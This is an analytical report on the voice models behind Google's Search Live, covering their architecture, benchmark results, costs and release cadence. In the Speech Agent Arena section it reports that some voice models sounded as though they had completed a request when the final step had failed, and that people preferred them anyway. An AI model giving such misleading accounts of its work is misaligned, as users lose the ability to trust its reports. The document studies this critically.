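The timing of the Spanish question also matters, because if the person speaks over the model, the server treats it as an interruption and discards the pending search. If they wait for a gap, there is no reply to cancel, so the search should continue. Google does not state this distinction, but it is the simplest way to reconcile its promise that users can keep talking during a search with its rule that interruptions cancel pending calls. A user who often talks over the voice could lose much of the benefit of background searching.

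All of this applies to functions that developers define themselves. The Live API also has a built-in Google Search tool, which developers turn on separately. According to Google's documentation for earlier models, the model might write and run a short piece of code to use this tool. It is unclear from that documentation whether the built-in search also runs in the background. Search Live could use either method, or an internal one that outside developers never see. Background calls make a continuous conversation possible, but users could still hear silence during a search if Search Live doesn't use them.

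### Producing the reply

The server sends the model's speech in small chunks, so the app can start playing the first before the model has finished the rest. Developers can choose among several voices and turn on affective dialog, which lets the model adapt its style to the user's tone. For example, the model might reply more briskly to someone with water running across the kitchen floor than to someone planning a weekend repair.

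The model returns only audio. An app that needs text has to request a transcript from the Live API or use a separate speech-to-text model such as Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which Google released in August. Search Live presumably gets its links from the search results, since they cannot come from the spoken words. In the faucet example, if the model had searched in English, the voice could be speaking Spanish while the links lead to English pages.

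In March, Google DeepMind said that all speech from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live carried SynthID, an inaudible watermark embedded in the audio. Google very probably kept it in Gemini 3.8 Live. People using Search Live already know the voice is synthetic, but if someone records a reply and passes it off as a human speaker, the watermark shows that AI produced it.

### What Extended Thinking does differently

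Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, which Google gave to Gemini Live but not to Search Live, can reason while it speaks, a feature Google calls background reasoning. For example, a user might ask which replacement part fits a faucet, whether the tools on the counter are enough to install it, and whether a plumber would cost less than buying the missing tools. While working through the problem, the model could open with "Let me check that…" and tell the user that it is still comparing the options.

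Google calls such remarks "conversational fillers". On release day, it published a documentation page that covered them together with background reasoning in Extended Thinking, according to Tech Dev Notes. Wheatley, however, attributes opening phrases such as "let me check that" to both models, so Search Live users may hear them too, for instance when a search begins. A filler phrase alone does not show which model is in use or how much reasoning is taking place.

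When an ordinary voice model ends its spoken turn, an app can assume it has finished. With Extended Thinking, the model may have spoken only a filler phrase and still be reasoning in the background. Google therefore provides a separate status signal that shows whether the model is still working or idle. Without it, an app might turn off its "working" animation while the model was still reasoning.

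Google describes Gemini 3.8 Live's reasoning as "interleaved", which usually means that a model alternates between reasoning and producing output. If Google means the same, a long stretch of reasoning would delay the model's next words, so it would be better suited to questions that need little reasoning.

| | 3.8 Live | Extended Thinking | 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Interleaved | In the background | Before the reply |
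| Thinking level | Not adjustable | Low, medium or high | Minimal (default), low, medium or high |
| Function calls | Background by default, blocking optional | Background only | Blocking only |
| Developer can set when the model reports a result | Yes | No | No |

Without Extended Thinking, Search Live can't reason at length during speech or use a higher thinking level. This probably makes little difference for the dripping handle, because the model has to recognize the faucet, find good instructions and summarize them, and the quality of the answer depends mostly on the search results. It would matter more for the question about parts, tools and a plumber's price, because the model has to combine several facts and a mistake about one could change the advice.

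The simpler model also has advantages for a search product. Google recommends it as the default for most voice applications that need a quick response. Developers can choose when it reports a search result, which they cannot do with Extended Thinking. They can also make it wait for a result when an early answer might mislead, such as when a user asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix.

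The earlier model's best scores came from its high thinking level, but the guide gives minimal as the default for developers, so those scores may not reflect performance at the default setting. Gemini 3.8 Live has no thinking level, so its test results in the Live API do not have this particular gap.

### The Gemini 3.8 Audio model card

Google publishes model cards, short documents on how it designed and evaluated each of its main models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists a card for Gemini 3.8 Audio, updated on 24 September 2026, nine days after Search Live changed models. The card covers Gemini 3.8 Live, its Extended Thinking version, and two text-to-speech models, Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS, which read written text aloud rather than hold a conversation.

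The index does not list the base model, the known limitations or the results of safety tests. The name does not reliably indicate the base model, because Google built Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on Gemini 3 Pro, which has a different number and size label. Gemini 3.8 Live may therefore not be based on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a text model that Google released two weeks earlier, even though they share a number.

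The March card is useful for comparison, but it is not evidence about the September model. Google DeepMind (2026) referred readers of that card to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations and acceptable uses. It also said that internal safety teams took part in development and that testing included red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A card that relies on the base model's list of limitations may omit problems specific to speech, such as mistaking a cough for an interruption or answering in the wrong language.

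## What independent tests found about Gemini 3.8 Live

The fullest independent results for Gemini 3.8 Live appear to be in the *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and compares their quality, speed and price. In its tests, Gemini 3.8 Live was much better than Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at taking turns in conversation and completing short tasks, and it cost developers less. The results for long customer-service calls were mixed, and people in blind comparisons liked the two models about equally.

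Artificial Analysis tests the developer versions of these models, so its results are only indirect evidence about Search Live.

### How the four tests work

Big Bench Audio tests reasoning with 1,000 spoken questions. Artificial Analysis based them on Big Bench Hard, a written test for language models, and used synthetic voices to read them aloud. The model answers in speech, and another AI model compares its answer with the official one. In one example from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, someone takes ten steps, turns around, takes four steps and then six more, and turns around again. The model has to work out whether they are back where they started, and the correct answer is yes. Other questions involve counting objects, judging whether an argument is valid, and working out who is telling the truth. Each question contains all the facts needed to answer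 it, so the test doesn't measure general knowledge.

Full Duplex Bench tests timing. In a full-duplex conversation, both sides can speak and listen at once, as on a telephone. Artificial Analysis uses parts of two versions of the test, which Lin and colleagues published in 2025, and combines four measures:

- whether the model stays silent when the user pauses in the middle of a thought
- whether it replies promptly once the user has finished
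- whether it deals with what the user says when they interrupt
- whether it keeps talking when the user only says "yeah" or "mm-hmm"

Waiting longer before every reply would improve the result on the first measure but worsen it on the second, so the model must distinguish a pause from the end of a turn to score well.

τ-Voice tests whether a model can handle a customer-service call from start to finish. Its maker, Sierra, sells AI customer-service agents. The tested model receives a policy document and a set of software tools, and an AI-simulated customer calls with a problem, such as a flight to change or a charge to dispute. After the call, the test software compares the company's database with the correct final state. A pleasant conversation earns nothing if the model rebooked the wrong flight. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* explains that the 278 tasks come from its earlier text benchmark, which allows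 a comparison between typed and spoken service.

The simulated customers in Artificial Analysis's original version of τ-Voice include an impatient woman from the suburbs, a woman in her eighties who needs help with technology, and callers with strong Bengali, Sichuanese and French accents. They read the model's own transcript to follow the call, so unclear pronunciation by the model would not confuse them.

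The Speech Agent Arena uses real people, whom Artificial Analysis screens and pays. Each participant completes the same task in separate calls with two unnamed models, then has to choose the one they preferred. In 15 of the 35 tasks, the model has to use software tools, for example to order two pizzas and a side dish for under $45. In the other 20, it only answers questions, such as when a pool opens on Sunday, using information in its instructions.

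Artificial Analysis turns the choices into Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. The expected share of people who prefer model A to model B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

People would split evenly between two models with equal ratings, and about 64% would choose a model rated 100 points higher than the other. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 is fixed at 1000 as the reference point.

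The Arena also calculates a task success rate for the 15 tasks with tools. One AI judge removes calls in which the participant did not really attempt the task. A second checks whether the model sent the correct final request to the software, with the right details and the right number of times. Booking a dental appointment for the wrong hour counts as a failure, even if the rest of the call went well.

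### Scores on 6 December 2026

These were Artificial Analysis's figures for the voice models Google has named for Search Live, and for Extended Thinking, on 6 December 2026:

| Measure | 2.5 Flash Native Audio | 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 3.8 Live | 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 68.6% | 71.3% | 96.6% | 91.7% | 97.7% |
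| Full Duplex Bench | 44.0% | 72.3% | 74.3% | 96.1% | 91.9% |
| τ-Voice 1.0 | 22.8% | 26.2% | 37.7% | 30.1% | 68.6% |
| Arena preference (Elo) | No score | 1078 | 1063 | 1063 | 927 |
| Task success | No score | 74.1% | 73.1% | 94.6% | 86.0% |
| Time to first audio | 0.63 s | 0.96 s | 2.99 s | 1.18 s | 1.35 s |
| Cost per hour of input audio | $1.42 | $1.50 | $1.75 | $0.84 | $3.50 |
| Overall index | No score | 62.8 | 70.9 | 76.0 | 79.1 |

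The first column combines two leaderboard entries. The Full Duplex Bench and τ-Voice scores are for the December 2025 version that Search Live received, and the other figures come from an entry without a release date. A version of that model with thinking turned on scored 90.7% on Big Bench Audio but took 3.87 seconds to start speaking.

Search Live did not receive Extended Thinking, the model with the strongest results from Google's September release. In Artificial Analysis' mid-November figures, Extended Thinking scored 82.6 on the overall index and 68.6% on τ-Voice, while Gemini 3.8 Live scored 74.5 and 30.1%. Ouyang and Jaganathan announced both models in a single post, so readers could easily attribute Extended Thinking's scores to Search Live.

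Extended Thinking reasoned better, but Gemini 3.8 Live did better on timing, task success, speed and cost. People also preferred Gemini 3.8 Live, which was rated 1063 to Extended Thinking's 927. With those ratings, about 69% of participants would be expected to choose it. Google may have chosen it for Search Live mainly to save money, but these scores suggest it may also have been the better choice for short conversations.

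### Turn-taking and task success

Gemini 3.8 Live scored 96.1% on Full Duplex Bench, compared with 74.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at high thinking. Task success rose from 73.1% to 94.6%.

These gains are also the most likely to have reached Search Live. Google has not disclosed which thinking level Search Live used before the move, but that hardly matters here because the older model scored about the same on both measures at either level.

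On Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* page, Google says its voice models can distinguish speech meant for them from background chatter and talk at the right time. The Full Duplex Bench result supports the claim about timing. The result may not be due entirely to the model, because the Live API's servers help detect when a person has stopped speaking, and better detection would also raise the score.

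Better handling of pauses would help anyone using Search Live, such as a person who stops mid-question to read a label, but users who still have to tap the Wave button would not benefit from better handling of spoken interruptions.

The gain in task success is too large to be sampling error. Before Gemini 3.8 Live was added, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* listed the older model at 71.8% with thinking set to high, with a 95% confidence interval of 66.4% to 76.7%. Gemini 3.8 Live scored far above that range.

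However, participants did not prefer the new model. Its rating of 1063 equals the older model's rating at high thinking and is 15 points below the older model's rating at minimal thinking. That 15-point gap is probably not meaningful, because the older model's ratings had a margin of error of about 30 points either way in the earlier leaderboard.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) offers a likely reason why people did not favor a model that failed so much less often. Participants judged what they heard, and tended to favor quick replies and natural voices. Some calls sounded as though the model had completed the request when the final step had failed. When the Arena opened in August, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at minimal thinking had the highest preference rating, although it failed about a quarter of its tasks.

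People using Search Live may likewise not realize that anything went wrong if the model searches for the wrong thing and then gives a fluent answer. Search Live could therefore have improved since September in ways that users haven't noticed.

### Reasoning and speed

Developers using Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had to choose between accuracy and speed. With thinking set to high, it got 34 of the 1,000 Big Bench Audio questions wrong but took 2.99 seconds to start replying. With thinking set to minimal, it started after 0.96 seconds but got 287 wrong. Gemini 3.8 Live started after 1.18 seconds, almost as fast as 3.1 on minimal, and got 83 wrong, much closer to 3.1's result on high.

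The older model's scores have risen slightly since its launch in March, when The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reported 95.9% at high thinking and 70.5% at minimal. Artificial Analysis also ran that test, according to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation*. The higher scores are probably due to a change Artificial Analysis made in May, when it updated the AI judge because it had sometimes missed correct answers in long-winded replies.

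Whether Search Live became faster in September depends on its earlier thinking level:

| Earlier setting, if Search Live used it | Change in time to first audio | Change in Big Bench Audio score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.22 seconds slower | 20.4 points higher |
| High | 1.81 seconds faster | 4.9 points lower |

If Google used minimal thinking, the default for developers, replies may have started slightly later after the switch but with much better reasoning. If Google used high thinking, replies became much faster and slightly less accurate. The leaderboard has no figures for low or medium thinking.

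Gemini 3.8 Live's delay of 1.18 seconds is still long for conversation. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article on a rival's voice models, puts the desirable delay for real-time use below half a second.

Artificial Analysis measures time to first audio on the Big Bench Audio questions, which are logic puzzles. The model might respond sooner to a request for a shop's opening hours, which takes little reasoning. The figure also excludes delays from web searches and the phone's connection, so it is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how long a Search Live user waits.

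The comparison between models is also uncertain because Extended Thinking's 1.35 seconds may be the wait for a filler phrase that comes before the useful part of the reply. The same could be true of Gemini 3.8 Live's time if it also uses filler phrases.

### Long customer-service calls and the overall index

On τ-Voice 1.0, Gemini 3.8 Live completed 30.1% of the calls. Its predecessor completed 37.7% at high thinking and 26.2% at minimal thinking.

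The scores suggest that extra reasoning helps on long calls. A τ-Voice call might require the model to check a ticket against an airline's rules, find another flight and apply the correct fee. On that test, high thinking raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's score by 11.5 points over minimal thinking, and Extended Thinking more than doubled the score of Gemini 3.8 Live. In the Arena's shorter tasks, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live did no better with high thinking, and Extended Thinking did worse than Gemini 3.8 Live. Most spoken searches are probably closer to the Arena tasks, so the drop on τ-Voice matters less for Search Live than it would for a company's telephone support.

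The leaderboard's charts are now headed τ-Voice 2.0, a newer version of the test, but on 6 December its summary table still showed the 30.1% from version 1.0. Version 2.0 has 150 tasks, uses a newer AI model to simulate the customer, and has only two voices. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable.

The overall index provides a way to estimate the missing score. It is the average of four results:

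Index = (Big Bench Audio + τ-Voice + Arena Score + task success) / 4

Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) / 400))

The Arena Score is the share of people who would be expected to prefer the model to an imaginary one with a rating of 800. For Gemini 3.8 Live in mid-November, the formula gives

(91.7 + 30.1 + 82.9 + 93.2) / 4 = 74.5

which matches the published index. In December the index was 76.0, and the same calculation with 30.1% would give only 74.6. The published figure fits a τ-Voice 2.0 score of about 36%:

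4 × 76.0 − 91.7 − 82.0 − 94.6 = 35.7

The method gives Gemini 3.1 Flash Live about 32% at high thinking and 23% at minimal, which puts Gemini 3.8 Live ahead of its predecessor at both levels on the newer test. These estimates could be off by a few points, because Artificial Analysis fixes the Elo rating it uses in the index when a model first qualifies, and that rating can differ from the one displayed. The four-point lead over the high setting is therefore too small to rely on. Gemini 3.8 Live was probably about as good at long calls as the older model with high thinking, and better than the older model with minimal thinking.

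Artificial Analysis has changed the index's components several times. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it in June as the average of Big Bench Audio, Full Duplex Bench and τ-Voice. In August the company added the Arena preference score and then replaced Full Duplex Bench with task success. The change since September came in December, when the company replaced τ-Voice 1.0 with version 2.0 and recalculated all the Arena results, according to *음성 대 음성 벤치마킹 방법론*, the Korean edition of its methodology.

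As a result, Extended Thinking fell from 82.6 to 79.1 between mid-November and 6 December, while Gemini 3.8 Live rose from 74.5 to 76.0. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 3.1 without any announced change to either model. Extended Thinking's autumn score of 82.6 is therefore not comparable with another model's December score.

The index also no longer includes turn-taking, one of Gemini 3.8 Live's largest improvements. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a test of speech models in realistic conditions, argues for reporting each ability separately instead of giving a single total. Gemini 3.8 Live scored 96.1% on timing but 30.1% on long calls, so someone choosing a model for spoken search would learn more from those two scores than from its index score of 76.0.

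### What five minutes of speech costs

Gemini 3.8 Live was the cheapest of the Google models in the table:

| Model | Cost per hour of input audio | Cost of five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash Native Audio | $1.42 | 11.8 cents |
| 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | $1.50 | 12.5 cents |
| 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | $1.75 | 14.6 cents |
| 3.8 Live | $0.84 | 7.0 cents |
| 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | $3.50 | 29.2 cents |

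The five minutes cover only the user's speech. Someone whose questions last ten seconds each would ask 30 in that time, and each question would cost about a quarter of a cent with Gemini 3.8 Live or about one cent with Extended Thinking.

The figures include the cost of the model's replies. Artificial Analysis adds up the cost of completing 40 Big Bench Audio questions and scales it to an hour of input, according to the Chinese edition of its leaderboard, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the list price of the input alone is $0.35 an hour, or about three cents for five minutes, so most of the measured cost comes from the model's output. A spoken search could cost more or less than the table suggests, depending on the length of the answer.

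These figures are what developers pay Google for access. Google's own cost of running Search Live depends on its computers, electricity and software, and may be much lower. It also includes web searches and camera images, which this test leaves out. The ratio between the models' prices is probably a better guide to Google's costs than the prices themselves. Extended Thinking costs developers about four times as much as Gemini 3.8 Live, which supports the idea that cost was a reason for giving Search Live the cheaper model.

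### What the tests leave out

None of the four tests checks whether answers from the web are correct. Big Bench Audio supplies the facts in each question, τ-Voice uses the records of fictional companies, and the Arena gives the model its information in advance or through test software. A model could do well on all of them and still repeat an error from an unreliable website, as earlier studies found AI search tools doing. The tests also don't check whether the links Search Live shows on screen support the spoken answer or lead to pages worth reading.

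Artificial Analysis's τ-Banking test comes closer to what Search Live does. The model plays a bank's customer-service agent and has to search 698 documents for the policy that applies to each request. Search Live also has to find the right page before answering, but the test's documents all come from one imaginary bank and presumably do not contradict each other as web pages do. The leaderboard's summary table has no τ-Banking scores.

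All four tests use only audio, so they don't show whether Gemini 3.8 Live is better at camera tasks such as recognizing a plant or identifying the cable someone is holding.

Average scores can also hide how consistent a model is. *EVA-Bench* (2026), by the business software company ServiceNow, measures consistency by repeating each of 213 business scenarios several times. In each scenario, an AI caller holds a spoken conversation with a voice agent. The benchmark scores accuracy and the quality of the experience separately, and none of the 12 systems it tested scored above 0.5 out of 1 on both measures in a single attempt.

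The researchers then compared how often a system succeeded in at least one attempt with how often it succeeded in all of them, and the median gap for accuracy was 0.44. A system with that gap might succeed at least once in 80% of scenarios but every time in only 36%. Accents and background noise also lowered scores, by as much as 0.314 on average. ServiceNow published the study in May, four months before Gemini 3.8 Live came out, so it can't show whether the new model is more consistent.

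The four tests also don't score whether a model understands how something was said, although this ability is one of the main arguments for native audio. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and three rival systems on tasks in which both the words and the delivery carried meaning. As the title suggests, a model may receive the sound of a speaker's voice without using the tone.

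The tests' largest omission for Search Live is probably languages other than English. τ-Voice 2.0 is entirely in English, as are the examples Artificial Analysis has published from Big Bench Audio and the Arena. The callers with foreign accents in τ-Voice 1.0 also spoke English. The tests provide almost no evidence about how well Gemini 3.8 Live answers in Hindi or Portuguese, or how well it switches languages partway through a conversation.

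Results in English may be a poor guide to other languages. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues) compared 11 models in real conversations across more than 60 languages. GPT-Realtime-1.5 often replied in the wrong language when a question was short and the surroundings were noisy, though the same model came third for preference in the Speech Agent Arena in August. Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio led the *Voice Showdown* baseline ranking for spoken replies. That is a good sign for Google's voice models in general, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio is two generations older than the model Search Live received in September.

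## The replacement by Gemini 4 Live and Google's pattern of releases

Google announced Gemini 4 Live on 2 December 2026, eleven weeks after it had moved Search Live to Gemini 3.8 Live. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) presented it alongside a separate model for spoken translation. The release was to give Search Live users a faster voice model, as well as text and pictures that appear on the screen while the voice is speaking.

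Schwartz reported that day that Gemini 4 Live was already powering Search Live, and that Google would bring the on-screen answers to users worldwide over the coming weeks. McNeal (2026) described the model itself as "rolling out starting today" in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*, so some people may have kept Gemini 3.8 Live a little longer.

Google announced several other features only for developers or for other products. According to TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026), developers got more than 2,000 preset voices, and some developers can copy a person's voice with that person's spoken consent. The Gemini app got voices with local accents from six countries. Developers can also try proactive video, in which the model monitors a camera feed and speaks when the scene changes. This would be useful in Search Live,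 for example to tell someone fixing a sink that the pipe is leaking again, but Google has not announced it for Search Live.

### Answers on the screen

Before December, Search Live showed links during a reply and a transcript on request. Google now promises "glanceable visual responses" tailored to the question. Its examples are product comparisons, local results and step-by-step instructions, which people can look at while they keep talking.

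Gemini 3.8 Live returned only audio, which was a weakness of the September version because some answers are easier to follow on a screen. If someone asks which of three vacuum cleaners would suit a home with a dog, and the voice reads out a price, a weight and a battery life for each, the listener has to remember nine numbers that a small table could show. On-screen instructions would also let a person halfway through a repair look back at step three without asking the voice to repeat it.

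Google has not explained whether Gemini 4 Live produces the text and pictures itself or whether another model in Search does. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is an obvious candidate. Stein (2026), in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, announced it for Google Search worldwide on 12 November and promised more visual responses. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, listed images, comparison tables and interactive tools among them. Search Live runs inside AI Mode and could use the same system. If separate models produce the spoken and visual parts, Google has to keep them consistent, so that a price given aloud matches the one in the table.

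The unfinished redesign that Rao found in October left more room for the answer and may have been preparation for this. People can use Search Live with the phone locked or in a pocket, but the visual answers will not help them then.

### What the tests measured

Artificial Analysis had results for Gemini 4 Live by 6 December, four days after its release:

| Measure | Gemini 3.8 Live | Gemini 4 Live, high thinking |
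|---|---|---|
| Time to first audio | 1.18 s | 0.39 s |
| τ-Voice (long service calls) | 30.1% | 75.0% |
| Big Bench Audio (reasoning) | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| Full Duplex Bench (turn-taking) | 96.1% | 94.5% |
| Task success | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Arena preference (Elo) | 1063 | 949 |
| Cost per hour of input audio | $0.84 | $4.15 |
| Overall index | 76.0 | 84.7 |

The new model's scores are for its high thinking level, which is optional. Google has not disclosed which level Search Live uses, and the leaderboard has no results for a lower level. Search Live users may therefore see a smaller improvement in reasoning than the table shows.

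### A faster start

Unlike Gemini 3.8 Live, Gemini 4 Live starts speaking within the half second that Artificial Analysis considers desirable for conversation. Only one model on the leaderboard, Raon SpeechChat, starts sooner, at 0.04 seconds, and it got just 57.5% of the reasoning questions right.

Google gives the same figure of 0.39 seconds, but it may be quoting Artificial Analysis, whose reasoning results it also used in March, rather than reporting a separate measurement.

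The wait that people notice will probably shrink by less than two-thirds. A total of 0.39 seconds cannot include the Live API's default pause of about 0.8 seconds at the end of a question. If the older model's figure also leaves it out, the wait at the default setting would be

Gemini 3.8 Live: 0.8 + 1.18 = 1.98 seconds

Gemini 4 Live: 0.8 + 0.39 = 1.19 seconds

before any delay from the network. That is a reduction of about 40%. Search Live may detect the end of a question in a quicker way, in which case the improvement would be closer to threefold.

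Gemini 4 Live may also start speaking before it has an answer. TestingCatalog reports that if a request requires several searches or other outside tools, the model responds at once to show it has understood, then carries on the conversation until the results arrive. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took almost three seconds to start speaking when set to high thinking. Gemini 4 Live starts in 0.39 seconds at its own high level, so it has probably not finished reasoning by then. An early "let me compare those" is still better than silence because it shows that the phone picked up the question, but the useful part of the reply comes later.

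### Longer tasks

On τ-Voice, the share of customer-service calls completed rose from 30.1% to 75.0%. The 30.1% dates from version 1.0 of the test, and the 75.0% probably does as well. The formula for the overall index, which now uses version 2.0, offers a check. Gemini 4 Live's Elo rating converts to an Arena Score of 70.2, and solving for the missing τ-Voice result gives

4 × 84.7 − 98.3 − 70.2 − 90.8 = 79.5

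Google reports that Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% on τ-Voice 2.0, which is almost the same number. The equivalent estimate for Gemini 3.8 Live was about 36%, so the new model completed more than twice as many calls on either version of the test.

Google's own comparison makes the gain look smaller because it puts the earlier score at 65.1%, which, according to TestingCatalog, Google attributes to Gemini 3.8 Live. That score almost certainly belongs to Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, for which the index formula gives 65.2%. Search Live never had Extended Thinking, so if it now uses a high thinking level, its users could see a much larger improvement on complicated requests than Google's comparison implies.

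### Higher cost and lower preference

On the same test questions, Gemini 4 Live at high thinking cost about 35 cents per five minutes of user speech, about five times the 7 cents for Gemini 3.8 Live. Developers pay the same rates for both models, according to TestingCatalog, so the extra cost probably comes from Gemini 4 Live generating more output, most of it presumably reasoning that the user never hears.

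This is a reason to doubt that Search Live uses high thinking for every question. In September Google gave Search Live the version built to handle many requests at low cost, and a fivefold increase would be hard to justify for a free service that mostly handles short questions. Search Live seems more likely to use a lower level, or one that varies with the question's difficulty.

People in Artificial Analysis's blind comparisons also preferred Gemini 3.8 Live, rated 1063, to Gemini 4 Live, rated 949. At those ratings, about 66% would be expected to choose the older model, and the gap is too wide to be chance. The falls in turn-taking and task success are much smaller, although Gemini 4 Live failed about nine tasks in a hundred instead of five.

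The thinking level may partly explain Gemini 4 Live's low preference rating. Gemini 3.8 Live with Extended Thinking was also rated far below the standard version, and high thinking did not raise the preference rating of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. Gemini 4 Live could do better at a lower thinking level, but Artificial Analysis has not yet reported that result.

Gemini 4 Live scored higher than Extended Thinking on every quality measure in the table and started almost a second sooner, though it cost somewhat more. Google can now use one model where it needed two in September, and Gemini Live and Search Live again share the same model. This makes Search Live harder to assess from outside, because Google can give the two products different thinking levels under a single name. In the autumn, outsiders could at least tell from the model names that Search Live had the lighter model.

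### Four releases in a year

Google has announced four voice models for Search Live by name:

| Announced | Model | Days since the last | Who received it in Search Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio | Not applicable | US users, over the following week |
| 26 March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 104 | Users in more than 200 countries and territories |
| 15 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Live | 173 | All users, that day |
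| 2 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Live | 78 | All users, starting that day |

The average interval is 118 days, or just under four months. Three intervals are too few to conclude that Google is speeding up its releases, especially since the shortest came right after the longest.

Google had no shortage of new models during the long gap in the middle. Google DeepMind's index dates the model cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash to 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. These are mainly text models, released about three weeks apart. Gemini Live also got a new voice model in late August, but Search Live apparently did not.

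In 2025, Gemini Live received more fluid and expressive speech a month before Search Live did, according to 9to5Google's *Google updating Search Live with Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio*. Google may use Gemini Live to try out new voice features before bringing them to Search. But both products changed models on the same day in March, September and December 2026, so this is at most an occasional practice.

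### Release on the same day as developers

In December 2025, developers could use the updated model immediately, while Search Live users in the United States received it over the next week. Since then, Google has released each new model to both groups on the same day. Its press text for the March release, reprinted by the Kenyan news site Newstrends, listed developers, business customers and users of Search Live and Gemini Live together. Google did the same with Gemini 3.8 Live in September. McNeal reported that Gemini 4 Live began rolling out to Search Live, Google AI Studio and the Live API on 2 December.

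Developers often find faults that a company's own testers miss, because they try a model in noisy shops, on cheap phones and in languages the company checked only briefly. With a same-day release, Search Live's users encounter those faults at the same time as developers. In the March press text, Google called the developer version a "preview", meaning that customers should expect changes, but did not use that word for Search Live, although many more people were about to use the model there.

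Google may have tested each model thoroughly in Search Live beforehand, with its own staff or a small share of users, but it has not described any such tests. If Search Live still uses a custom version of Gemini, as Google said it did at launch, it may not have the same faults as the version developers use.

### The menu in AI Mode

Two weeks before the September switch, Google had offered Gemini 3.8 Flash in AI Mode only to Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, who had to tap a plus sign and choose the model from a menu (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Using Gemini 3.8 Flash*). Robby Stein, a vice president of product at Google Search, called the model "our most intelligent workhorse model yet".

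| | Gemini 3.8 Flash in AI Mode | Gemini 3.8 Live in Search Live |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 September 2026 | 15 September 2026 |
| Who received it | Paying subscribers | Everyone |
| How they got it | Chose it from a menu | Google switched them automatically |

Google limits only some of its new models in written search to subscribers. Ten weeks later, it gave Gemini 4 Hydrogen to all Search users worldwide, in every language that AI Mode supports, as Sood reported. For Search Live, Google has announced only general releases since the feature left Labs.

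A menu of models may suit a spoken product less well. People often use Search Live while cooking or walking, and few would stop to compare model names. Each extra model also needs computing capacity ready to respond within a fraction of a second. Google has not cited either of these reasons.

### The case for and against replacing the model for everyone

Google has not defended this practice in general terms, and no critic appears to have attacked it in the case of Search Live. Google's announcements suggest an argument for it. The company said the March model made the worldwide expansion possible, and people who gained Search Live in their own language that week paid nothing and changed no settings. Most of them would not have received it if Google had limited the model to subscribers.

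A single model is also easier to maintain. When Google fixes a fault, everyone gets the fix, including people who never change their settings. That matters most for serious faults, such as dangerous advice about cleaning products.

Outsiders get little time to examine a model before Google replaces it. Automated tests can be finished in time, as Artificial Analysis's four-day turnaround shows, but they cover the developer version. People have to check Search Live's answers against the web, and a study as large as the European broadcasters' study of AI news answers would be difficult to complete and publish in 78 days. By the time it appeared, Google could dismiss the results as out of date.

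McNeal took a different view of the pace. He wrote of Gemini 3.8 Live, then eleven weeks old, that "In terms of AI, the model has been around for a while." That is fair by industry standards, but eleven weeks is a short time for people who use the service occasionally, some of whom may have spoken to the model only once or twice.

Google has also announced no way for Search Live users to return to Gemini 3.8 Live. If the preference ratings apply to Search Live at all, a good number of users would rather have kept the older model. Developers, by contrast, select a model by name and can normally stay with an older one until Google retires it.

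Google could meet much of this objection by keeping the previous voice model available for a few months, and it already offers a similar choice in AI Mode's menu. But it would then have to run two real-time models for a free service, and probably few people would use the older one.
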